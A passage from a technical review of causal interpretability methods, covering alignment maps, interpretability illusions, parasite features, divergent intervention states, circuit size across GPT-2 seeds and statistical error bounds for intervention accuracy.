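A test can also fail to find a match because of how the map was trained. For an untrained Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the map's loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly fell. Stopping at step 5,000 would have led to the conclusion that no match existed. Among five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds, one learned the task but gave no good match even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not trained that map well enough.

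A failed search for an alignment map, even over a wide class of maps, is therefore much weaker evidence against an algorithm than a proof that no map exists. Two inputs with identical activations provide such a proof for the layer holding a and b + c, but this kind of proof is unavailable for a language model whose activations determine the whole prompt.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

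Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses but stores non-linearly, but if they allow any invertible map, a match is almost no evidence of which algorithm the network uses. Limiting the map's flexibility avoids both extremes, but researchers have no agreed way to set the limit. They had a similar debate earlier about how complex a probe should be.

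The dilemma is more serious if networks store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several examples, including language models that place weekdays on a circle and numbers on a helix. But the circle doesn't count against DAS, which can swap the whole plane containing it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues classify such features as multi-dimensional but linear. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

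Smaller networks contain stronger candidates for non-linear representations, such as the onion-like ones in recurrent networks, which are clearly non-linear. Researchers also reported a non-linear representation of the board in a network trained on the game Othello, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A representation can therefore appear non-linear because researchers tested for the wrong variable.

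The Pythia results also seem to favour linear maps, since the linear score rises as the model learns the task, while the most flexible map scores nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't formalise it. The linear score sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even the linear map may have learned part of the task. Choosing linear maps because their results match our expectations also risks circularity. A low linear score early in training could mean that the model does not yet have the variable being tested for, or that it has the variable in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

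They advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have reason to think a variable is linear can restrict the map accordingly. Researchers without such a reason have to weigh the accuracy of a match against the complexity of the map that produced it.

### Two networks trained to use different algorithms

To see what the dilemma means for comparing networks, it helps to have two whose algorithms we already know. Sutter and colleagues trained such a pair. The networks received six objects and had to compute

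(P and Q) or (Q and R),

where P, Q and R say whether the first, second and third pairs of objects match. By the distributive law, this is the same as Q and (P or R), which gives two natural algorithms. The AND-first model stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", then combines them with OR. The OR-first model stores Q and "P or R", then combines them with AND.

Neither algorithm's variables determine the other's. The AND-first model's variables are both false whether only the second pair matches or no pair does, but the OR-first model's variable Q differs between these cases. The OR-first model's variables are the same whether only the first two pairs match or only the last two do, but the AND-first model's variables differ.

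Sutter and colleagues trained a separate network to use each algorithm, with the method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. During training, they swapped activations between inputs at fixed sets of neurons in the second layer and adjusted the network's weights until its outputs matched the algorithm's. They assigned each variable 12 of the layer's 24 neurons. Both networks solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. They then froze the networks and searched the second layer for each algorithm. The table gives approximate scores for the best of ten runs.

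| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Neurons or linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-first | AND-first | 100% | 100% |
| AND-first | OR-first | 75% | Close to 100% |
| OR-first | OR-first | 100% | 100% |
| OR-first | AND-first | 65% | 100% |

With neurons or linear maps, each network perfectly matches the algorithm it was trained to implement but matches the other poorly, so the two networks are not mechanistically equivalent with respect to either algorithm. With non-linear maps, the same networks are equivalent, or very nearly equivalent, with respect to both.

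The AND-first network's second layer evidently holds more than the two variables its intended algorithm needs, "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the non-linear matches must rely on the extra information. If the layer held only those two variables, its activations would be the same when only the second pair matched as when none did. With these two cases as base inputs, and "P or R" taken from a source where it was true, the OR-first model would predict "true" for the first and "false" for the second. No map could produce both answers from identical activations.

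Under the theorem's assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, so any two such networks count as mechanistically equivalent. Mechanistic equivalence then reduces to behavioural equivalence, and naming a shared algorithm adds no information. In the Pythia experiments, the criterion was even weaker than behavioural equivalence, because trained and untrained models both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) but answered ordinary prompts differently.

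Finding a match in both networks with a RevNet alignment map is therefore weak evidence that they share an algorithm. The evidence is stronger if the same kind of map, with the same amount of training, fails on an untrained network or on a rival algorithm. Without this comparison, the score could reflect what the map has learned to compute in each network.

A difference between two networks' linear scores may not mean that they compute differently. They could use the same variables but store them differently, so that a rotation finds them in only one network. Sutter and colleagues describe a possible case in networks trained on the same task without being steered towards either algorithm. In the last two layers, the linear score for the AND-first model rose early in training and then fell, while the non-linear score stayed nearly perfect. They suggest that the network may have kept the algorithm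 but switched to a non-linear encoding. It could equally have stopped using the algorithm while its activations still held enough information for the RevNet to reproduce it. Both explanations fit these scores, so comparing the scores before and after the fall would not settle whether the network's mechanism had changed.

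## Spurious matches under linear maps: subject gender, verb number and the carry digit

Restricting alignment maps to rotations makes the interchange test harder to pass but doesn't prevent spurious matches. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how swapping values along a single direction in a layer can produce one. The swap can change the output only if the base and source inputs differ along that direction and moving along it affects the output. A direction can get these two properties from different parts of the layer, even if the network never connects those parts in normal use.

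Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network that has three hidden neurons and copies its input. On input x, the hidden neurons and the output are

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃,

so y = x. The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant: it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal.

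With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping h₃ gives 5, as it should, and swapping h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. We can also swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The inputs differ by 4 in h₁, and this swap raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds for every base and source, although neither neuron carries the signal from input to output.

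Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which in GPT-2 small expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses them back to 768. The compression step therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, along which activations can differ between inputs without affecting the MLP's output.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

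Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification. In GPT-2 small, the subject-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to the name movers in layers 9 to 11. They send this signal through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

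The experimenters used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 prefer the wrong name. They measured how often this happened and how much the swap reduced the correct name's lead in log-odds. A 100% reduction means that the average lead is zero.

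They also repeated each swap without the disconnected part of the direction, which for the MLP is the part in the null space. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later head, so there they removed the part that three name movers cannot read.

| What the test swaps | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
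| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly increases the correct name's lead, but swapping one direction inside it removes almost half of that lead. Most of this effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. The experimenters found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

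The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. It is also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS therefore found both a misleading direction and a convincing one in the same network.

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the illusion when a larger model, GPT2-XL, recalled facts. For one pair of facts at a time, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of this direction eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole layer had a negligible effect.

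They also showed that such swaps are roughly equivalent to rank-one edits, small changes to a layer's weights that researchers use to alter a single fact. This could explain why these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look spurious, as with h₃ in the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. If we swap using only the second part, with the same base and source as before, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so h₃ loses 80% of its effect by this test.

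The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and these can include directions in the null space of the next step. Part of a genuine variable can therefore be disconnected from that step's output.

In this network, the test is even less useful than the reply suggests, because it can't identify h₃ with or without rescaling. The same calculation leaves the mixture of h₁ and h₂ with 40% of its effect, so the spurious direction looks more genuine than h₃. The result changes if the connected part is rescaled to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do. A swap along the rescaled direction then gives the full output of 5 for both h₃ and the mixture, because only one direction in this layer affects the output. This contradicts Wu and colleagues, who write that rescaling would make h₃ look worse.

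One could even doubt that h₃ is the only genuine direction. After a suitable rotation, the hidden layer has three coordinates that all vary with the input and contribute x, −x and x to the output. Swapping either the first or the third gives the source's value. Wu and colleagues regard this as one network matching an algorithm in two places, and Makelov and colleagues grant that the distinction is artificial in this example.

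The distinction is less artificial in GPT-2, where the genuine signal travels through the residual stream and the misleading direction lies in the MLP. A rotation that exchanged their roles would have to mix two separate network components. An MLP might also contain two copies of the signal whose effects cancel, which would explain why swapping the whole layer has no effect. But the results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a misleading direction, and Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many contain cancelling copies.

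The null-space test alone is inconclusive, but the other controls support Makelov and colleagues. Swapping the whole layer and randomising its weights both suggest that the trained MLP contributes little to this signal, and neither requires splitting the direction into parts.

Wu and colleagues also object that an IIA of 4% amounts to finding nothing, compared with around 85% for Alpaca. They note that halving the lead, measured in log-odds, may lower a probability only from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 starts with an average lead of about 33 to 1, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7% would leave about 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect, though it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with this much influence could change it reliably.

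A researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled here. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they measured an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The factual-recall swaps did change answers, but each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to match the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and it would probably not work on other facts.

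### States that ordinary inputs never produce

The misleading swap in the copying network sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is zero on every ordinary input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and show that swaps often produce them. For example, suppose a layer's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Enough swaps will produce points outside almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

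Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in three existing methods, including Boundless DAS, which was used in the Alpaca experiment. In each case, the states after intervention were further from the natural states than samples of natural states were from each other.

Divergence can be harmless, for example when a later layer responds only to the sign of a coordinate. If that coordinate is usually 1 for some inputs and 2 for others, swapping its value between them may create a combination of coordinate values that never occurs naturally, but the sign stays the same and so does the output.

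Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B using three neurons, and answers A if any of them is active. Two respond to ordinary A inputs, while the third responds to no ordinary input. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs changes the answer from B to A, but only because it activates the third neuron. Someone who looked only at the answer might conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises A.

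A hidden pathway can also affect behaviour that the experimenter has not tested. In an extended version of this network, a context value can make the network answer C. On ordinary inputs, no context below 1 does this, but after the intervention any context above 0.75 does. An experiment that used only contexts below 0.75 would miss the change.

Whether divergence is a problem depends on the claim. An intervention that works through a hidden pathway shows that the direction can control the output, but it is poor evidence that the network normally uses the direction that way.

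Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average the natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalise the alignment map if the swapped state is far from this average. With Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, training with the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting maps transferred better to new classes. But Grant and colleagues caution that even a small divergence can activate a hidden pathway.

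### Linking gender to verb number

*Parasite Features* describes spurious matches that need not involve unusual states. Its main example is an absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "the man next to the counter" would take "is" and "the woman next to the counter" would take "are". A competent language model does not follow this rule, but it may have a discriminative direction, which separates masculine from feminine subjects, and a steering direction, which makes the next verb singular or plural. If an alignment map links these two directions when the network itself does not, the feature it finds is a parasite feature.

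A layer with two coordinates is enough to show when this is possible. The first coordinate, gender, is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and has no effect on the verb. The second, number, makes the verb plural when it is above 0 and singular when it is below. All the subjects in the experiment are singular, so number is always −k for some positive k.

Let the base be "the man" and the source "the woman". Their activations, (−1, −k) and (1, −k), differ by 2 in gender and not at all in number. A rotation lets us swap along any unit direction (cos t, sin t), where t is its angle from the gender axis. The two inputs differ by 2 cos t along this direction, so the swap raises number by

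2 cos t × sin t = sin 2t.

This is largest at 45°, where it equals 1. A rotation can therefore make the verb plural only if k is less than 1, so none can if k is 3. If k is 0.5, the swap at 45° moves number from −0.5 to 0.5, and "is" becomes "are".

An invertible linear map has no such limit, because it can read along one direction and write along another. Let the new coordinates be

z₁ = gender and z₂ = number − m × gender,

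where we can choose m freely. On the base, z₁ is −1 and z₂ is −k + m. If we take z₁ = 1 from the source and convert back, number becomes −k + 2m, which is positive whenever m is more than k/2. For k = 3, choosing m = 2 moves number from −3 to 1.

With k = 3 and m = 3, the swap moves "the man" from (−1, −3) to (1, 3). If plural subjects have a number coordinate of 3, this is exactly where "the women" would be. The swapped state would then show no divergence when compared with the network's states on all English sentences. It would look unusual only when compared with the states for singular subjects.

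How much rotations protect against this depends on the size of the gender values, which has no effect on the verb. If gender were −10 or +10 instead of −1 or +1, a rotation could raise number by up to 10 and would succeed with k = 3, even though the network would choose its verbs exactly as before.

### When a linear map can link two directions

*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

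1. The discriminative direction separates the inputs. Those with the feature lie above a threshold δ_disc, and those without it lie below −δ_disc.
2. The steering direction controls the output. Above a threshold δ_steer, the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts when the feature is present. Below −δ_steer, it gives the output predicted when the feature is absent.
3. The two directions do not lie along the same line, and

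gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

Here, gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and a steering threshold, and max is the largest distance of any ordinary activation from zero, both measured along the steering direction. Spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

The inequality holds when some value of m meets two requirements, where m is the distance a swap moves the activation along the steering direction per unit of difference along the discriminative direction. First, inputs of different classes differ by more than 2δ_disc, so a swap between them moves the activation by more than 2mδ_disc, and 2mδ_disc must be at least max + δ_steer to change the output from any starting point. Second, inputs of the same class differ by at most spread, and a swap between them must move the activation by less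 than gap, or it might change an output that should stay the same.

Suppose gender now varies slightly, from 0.9 to 1.1 for feminine subjects and from −1.1 to −0.9 for masculine ones. If number is always −3 and the steering thresholds are ±0.1, the right side of the inequality is 3.1/1.8, or about 1.7, and the left side is 2.9/0.2 = 14.5. Any m between these values works, so m can take a wide range of values even though gender varies within each cluster.

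The conditions concern only how the activations are arranged and what happens when they are changed, so none of them requires the network to use the discriminative direction to set the steering direction.

A similar theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. The main one is δ_disc > max + δ_steer, which reduces to k < 1 in the simple gender example. The published proof subtracts one direction from the other, which appears to push the output the wrong way, but adding them gives the intended result.

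The main theorem's conclusion also requires the network to agree with the algorithm on ordinary inputs, because for swaps within a class the proof shows only that the network's output stays the same. The absurd grammar rule does not meet this condition. If we swap gender between two feminine subjects, the verb stays singular, but the rule predicts a plural. Testing ordinary sentences would therefore reveal the mismatch immediately.

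### Gender and verbs in Pythia-1b

To test whether training produces such maps, the experimenters compared rotations with a slightly larger class of maps. Each map in this class rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two coordinates. This class is far more restrictive than the set of all linear maps, but it allows the separate reading and writing directions that the two-coordinate example required.

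The first experiment used maps trained to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters. The maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs, with the swap made at the last token of the subject. Swaps between subjects of the same gender were supposed to leave the verb unchanged, so the training target differed from the literal grammar rule. The score was the log of how much the swap increased the odds of the intended verb form.

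The extended maps had strong effects in many layers, while rotations had weaker and less consistent effects. Two other models gave mixed results. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best extended map multiplied the odds by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 and 13. Rotations may therefore have found a parasite feature in GPT-2 Medium without the extra linear map, although the experimenters leave the explanation open.

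This rule is not a believable explanation of how Pythia chooses verbs, so the match is unlikely to mislead anyone. Readers are more likely to be misled by a spurious match when the algorithm is plausible.

### The carry digit in Llama 3.1 8B

The second experiment tested a plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits, carries one if their sum is more than 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Swapping in the source's carry should change the base's answer to 81.

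Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of these problems correctly, but in the MIB benchmark, rotations had failed to find the carry variable. The extended maps, trained on 34,400 pairs, found a convincing match, with the best result in layer 20. A researcher could reasonably have concluded that Llama uses a carry variable and that rotations are too restrictive to find it.

To check this interpretation, the experimenters drew an intervention landscape for the best layer in each experiment by moving test prompts to points throughout the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recording how the output changed. In both experiments, the two classes of prompt differed in position along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. Moving a prompt from one class's position to the other's would therefore leave the output about the same. The swap changes only one coordinate, which moves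 the prompt partly along both diagonals, so it does affect the output.

They also drew a landscape for a rule that Pythia does follow, that singular subjects take singular verbs and plural subjects take plural ones. Each class lay in the region that produces its own verb form. Moving from one class to the other changed the verb, as expected if the network uses the difference between the classes to choose the verb form.

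The difference between the classes runs in a direction that doesn't affect the output, and a linear change of coordinates would not alter that. The right angle between the diagonals is not significant in itself, because a linear map can change angles.

Another check required the carry to change the answer by 1 instead of 10, and further runs used each number from 2 to 9. Extended maps succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps in every case, even though Llama adds correctly and so doesn't, for example, add 7 whenever the ones digits produce a carry.

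*Parasite Features* takes this as a further sign that the original match is spurious. This is not conclusive, because a network that really used a carry might also contain a direction that changes its answer by 7. But the result shows that a high score under these maps is very weak evidence for the algorithm, since almost any effect of the carry would also have scored highly.

Testing the maps on new words does not reliably reveal these matches either. In a third task, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The experimenters trained a map to make entertainment nouns lead to "positive" and food nouns to "negative", regardless of the adjectives. On nouns and adjectives that were not used in training, swaps between the two categories multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37. The match was imperfect because swaps within a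 category also shifted the answer.

Testing with new names showed that the flexible map's match on an untrained Pythia model was spurious, but a parasite feature can pass that test because it combines two directions that both work for new words. One direction carries the network's general distinction between food and entertainment, and the other steers its answer whatever the sentence is about.

### How strong is the evidence that the carry match is spurious?

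The experimenters then removed the learned two-dimensional subspace from layer 20 while Llama did ordinary addition. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead, ten times, gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points. Removing the learned subspace therefore had slightly more effect than removing a random one, but the effect was still very small.

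If this subspace were the only place where Llama held a carry it still needed, removing it should have done much more damage. With random ones digits, 45% of problems need a carry, and a model that always omitted it would get all of these wrong.

*Parasite Features* treats the small drop as strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't use the subspace at layer 20, because later parts of a language model sometimes take over the work of parts that an experimenter has disabled. Llama might also hold another copy of the carry elsewhere, or might have finished using the carry before layer 20. The experimenters could not run the same check on the grammar rule, because Pythia doesn't follow that rule.

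A deeper difficulty is that the definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term *Parasite Features* acknowledges using informally. It suggests two conditions that should generally be sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, as gender and verb number do in English. The other is that they don't interact inside the network, so that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change the steering threshold. Neither condition is necessary, because a network might process two related features separately, or it might cancel the effect of an interaction between two directions.

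The grammar rule is a clear case, because we know that a subject's gender shouldn't determine a verb's number in English. The carry is less clear, because arithmetic does connect it to the tens digit, so we have to rely on the landscape, the ablation and the success of the absurd variants. Together these make it likely that the carry match is spurious, but they don't show that Llama has no carry variable. As *Parasite Features* acknowledges, Llama could store one in a non-linear form.

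### The consequences for comparing networks

A parasite feature can make two networks appear to differ when they compute in the same way. *Parasite Features* describes a language model and a copy that differs only by one extra neuron, which records the subject's gender but affects nothing else in the network. Both models choose verbs by the same steps. If the original has lost the subject's gender by the layer under test, a linear map can link gender to verb number only in the copy. A test for that link would then distinguish the two models solely because of the extra neuron.

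The opposite error, a false match, may matter more. Suppose Network A adds by carrying, while Network B has memorised the sums. Network B may still have one direction that separates problems with a carry from those without, and another that changes its answer by 10. If these directions meet the theorem's conditions, both networks can score 100% for the carry algorithm.

Both networks would answer ordinary problems correctly, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the error. Requiring a rotation would help if Network B's two kinds of problem were close together compared with the distance its activations had to move to change the answer. A landscape could also help if Network A's prompts lay in the regions that produce their own answers and Network B's did not. But that comparison would work only if training found the carry that Network A actually uses, and it might find a parasite feature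 in Network A too.

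## Equal accuracy, different circuits: networks that differ only in random seed

A parasite feature depends on an alignment map that links two unrelated directions. Researchers can avoid this problem by swapping whole components, such as hidden units or attention heads, without a map. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a recent preprint, uses such swaps to compare networks that perform a task equally well. It counts how many components an experimenter has to swap before a network gives the output it would give for the source input.

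Let μ(S) be the share of swaps of a set of components S after which the network gives the answer that the source calls for. The circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of components in the smallest set that exceeds the threshold:

M(τ) = min{ |S| : μ(S) > τ }.

### How many units carry parity

The experimenters first measured circuit size in 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read bits one at a time and output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In each test, a network reads three base bits in one run and three source bits in another. The experimenters copy the values of the chosen hidden units from the source run into the base run, where the network then reads three more bits. The swap succeeds if its output is the parity of the source bits and the last three bits together.

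Suppose the base is 110, the source is 100 and the last three bits are 010. Without a swap, the input contains three 1s, so the network should answer "odd". If the swapped units carry the parity, it should answer "even", because the source and the last three bits together contain two 1s.

There were only 512 combinations of bits and 64 sets of units, so the experimenters could compute every success rate exactly. All 30 networks had 100% accuracy on the task, but at a threshold of 90%, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

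### Six versions of GPT-2

The experimenters then studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and five other models with the same architecture. A Stanford project called Mistral trained those five on the same data with the same procedure but different random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

Each source prompt was the same as its base prompt except that it repeated the other name, so the two had different correct answers. The experimenters replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on the source prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the source's answer. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, so that they would not miss a smaller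 circuit outside the 14.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
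| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The figure of four for GPT-2 small is based on only its 14 preselected heads, so a set of three heads elsewhere in the model might also exceed 95%.

The contrast between GPT-2 small and the other models is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately and the Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently. The five Stanford models differ only in seed. At a threshold of 90%, all five need two heads. At 95%, three models need two heads and the other two need three. At 98%, all five would need three, because no pair of heads reaches that level and the best three always exceed it.

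Circuit size turns a continuous difference into a whole number. The best pairs in the five models succeed on between 90.5% and 97.5% of swaps, so any threshold between these values splits the models into two groups. Circuit size can also change during training, as it can between seeds. In one of the Stanford models, the circuit size at 95% went from two to three and back to two in the second half of training, while task accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. It is more likely that the best pair's success rate drifted across the threshold than that the model changed its algorithm twice.

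The success rates are exact for the 2,048 pairs of prompts, but those pairs are only a sample of what the experimenters' templates can produce. For a rate of 90.5%, the standard error is about 0.65 percentage points, more than the gap to the 90% threshold, so on new prompts GPT-2 small might need four heads and seed 343 might need three. The split at 95% is less likely to change, because the best pairs of heads in seeds 49 and 343 fall more than four points short.

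### Does a different circuit mean a different algorithm?

Two networks can use the same algorithm but have different circuit sizes. Network 1 in the sum example stores S = a + b in one neuron. Suppose another network stores half of S in each of two neurons and adds both halves to c. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), swapping one of these neurons gives 1.5 + 4.5 + 3 = 9, but swapping both gives 12, which is what the S-model predicts. The circuit size for S is therefore one in Network 1 and two in the other network, although both compute a + b and then add c.

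Equal circuit sizes don't imply the same algorithm either. Networks 1 and 2 use different algorithms, but each stores its intermediate sum in a single neuron.

The parity networks may differ only in how many units they spread parity over. The experimenters swapped whole units, so a network that stores parity along one direction spread over four units counts as having a circuit of size four. Rotating the activations might reveal a single direction that carries parity in each of the 30 networks. The networks would then all match the same algorithm with the same number of coordinates.

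The IOI test is also limited because the algorithm always predicts the source's answer. Swapping all 144 heads at the last token reproduces the source run, since that token is the same in both prompts. Some set of heads must therefore succeed about as often as the model answers correctly, whatever algorithm the model uses. The test measures how many heads carry the information that determines the answer, but it doesn't show what steps the model takes to get there.

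The circuits of the five Stanford models are more alike than a list of head numbers suggests, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and only the layers are comparable. Head 4 of layer 8 and head 0 of layer 9 form the best pair in at most one model, but in each of the five, the only pair that exceeds 90% has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, all three heads are subject-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. The Stanford models may divide the task differently among their heads, perhaps because one head in layer 9 or 10 has a large direct effect on the answer. Testing this would require finding out what each head does, for example by representing subject inhibition and name moving as separate variables, as Senthil Kumar did, or by swapping activations between models.

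Some larger models differ in circuit size at several thresholds. Three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models could name a country's capital with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% and 95% thresholds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each needed three. At 50%, it needed one and the others each needed two. These results are less likely to depend on the choice of threshold, but the models differ in size as well as training, and the predicted result of each swap is again only the source's answer.

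### The cost of claims near a threshold

The experimenters computed the success rates for GPT-2 by running every swap on a fixed set of prompts. When the supply of prompts is unlimited, researchers have to sample, and the number of interventions they need depends mainly on how far the true success rate is from the threshold.

Suppose they want to claim that some set of components has a success rate above τ, with a probability of at most α of making the claim when it is false. If the best set has a success rate of τ + Δ, any method that is certain to establish a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least about

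2τ(1 − τ) ln(1/α) / Δ²

interventions when Δ is small. For a threshold of 90% and an error probability of 5%, this is roughly 0.54/Δ². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the cost. The reason is that random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many observations.

The table gives the exact lower bound and the median number of interventions that the experimenters' method needed in one recurrent network. The claim was that at most three of the network's units were enough.

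| Gap above the 90% threshold | Lower bound | Interventions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

The same law applies to the language models. Two heads are enough for both seed 81 and seed 343, but establishing this took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343, or 186 times as many. The best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time for seed 81 and 90.5% for seed 343.

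A simplified version of the method uses a threshold of 90% and starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, after each successful swap and by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, after each failure. If the true success rate is 90%, these multipliers average exactly 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the true rate is 95%, the score tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 180 swaps. Researchers can check the score after every swap and stop as soon as it reaches 20, because the 5% limit on error covers the whole run.

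Searching many sets adds little to the number of swaps needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If we divide the starting score equally among 470 candidate sets, the best set's multiplier has to reach 9,400 instead of 20, which takes about 550 swaps at a success rate of 95%.

It is much riskier to test many sets on the same prompts and report the best result without accounting for the search, because the best set often scored well by chance. In the experiments, this practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The experimenters' own method accepted none in 3,600 trials.

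Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more work, because researchers must rule out every smaller set. In instruction-tuned models, this took roughly a thousand interventions for all the single heads and between 110,000 and 330,000 for all the pairs. To establish that two networks have different circuit sizes, researchers have to find a small set that works in one network and rule out every set of that size in the other.

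### Error bounds for interchange intervention accuracy

These methods test whether a success rate exceeds a threshold. To report an IIA score with an error bound, researchers can use a method from Asiaee, published at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The first step is to state which inputs and which interventions the score averages over. For n independent swaps from that distribution, the measured score then lies within

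√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true score with probability at least 1 − δ. With 5,000 swaps and δ = 5%, the error is at most 1.9 percentage points.

This bound assumes that researchers choose n in advance. If they watch the score and stop when it seems good enough, they are more likely to stop when it is high by chance. Asiaee's simplest correction allows for a check after every swap, but widens the bound at 5,000 swaps to 4.6 points. A second method accounts for how much the results vary, and needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps to establish high scores in the experiments.

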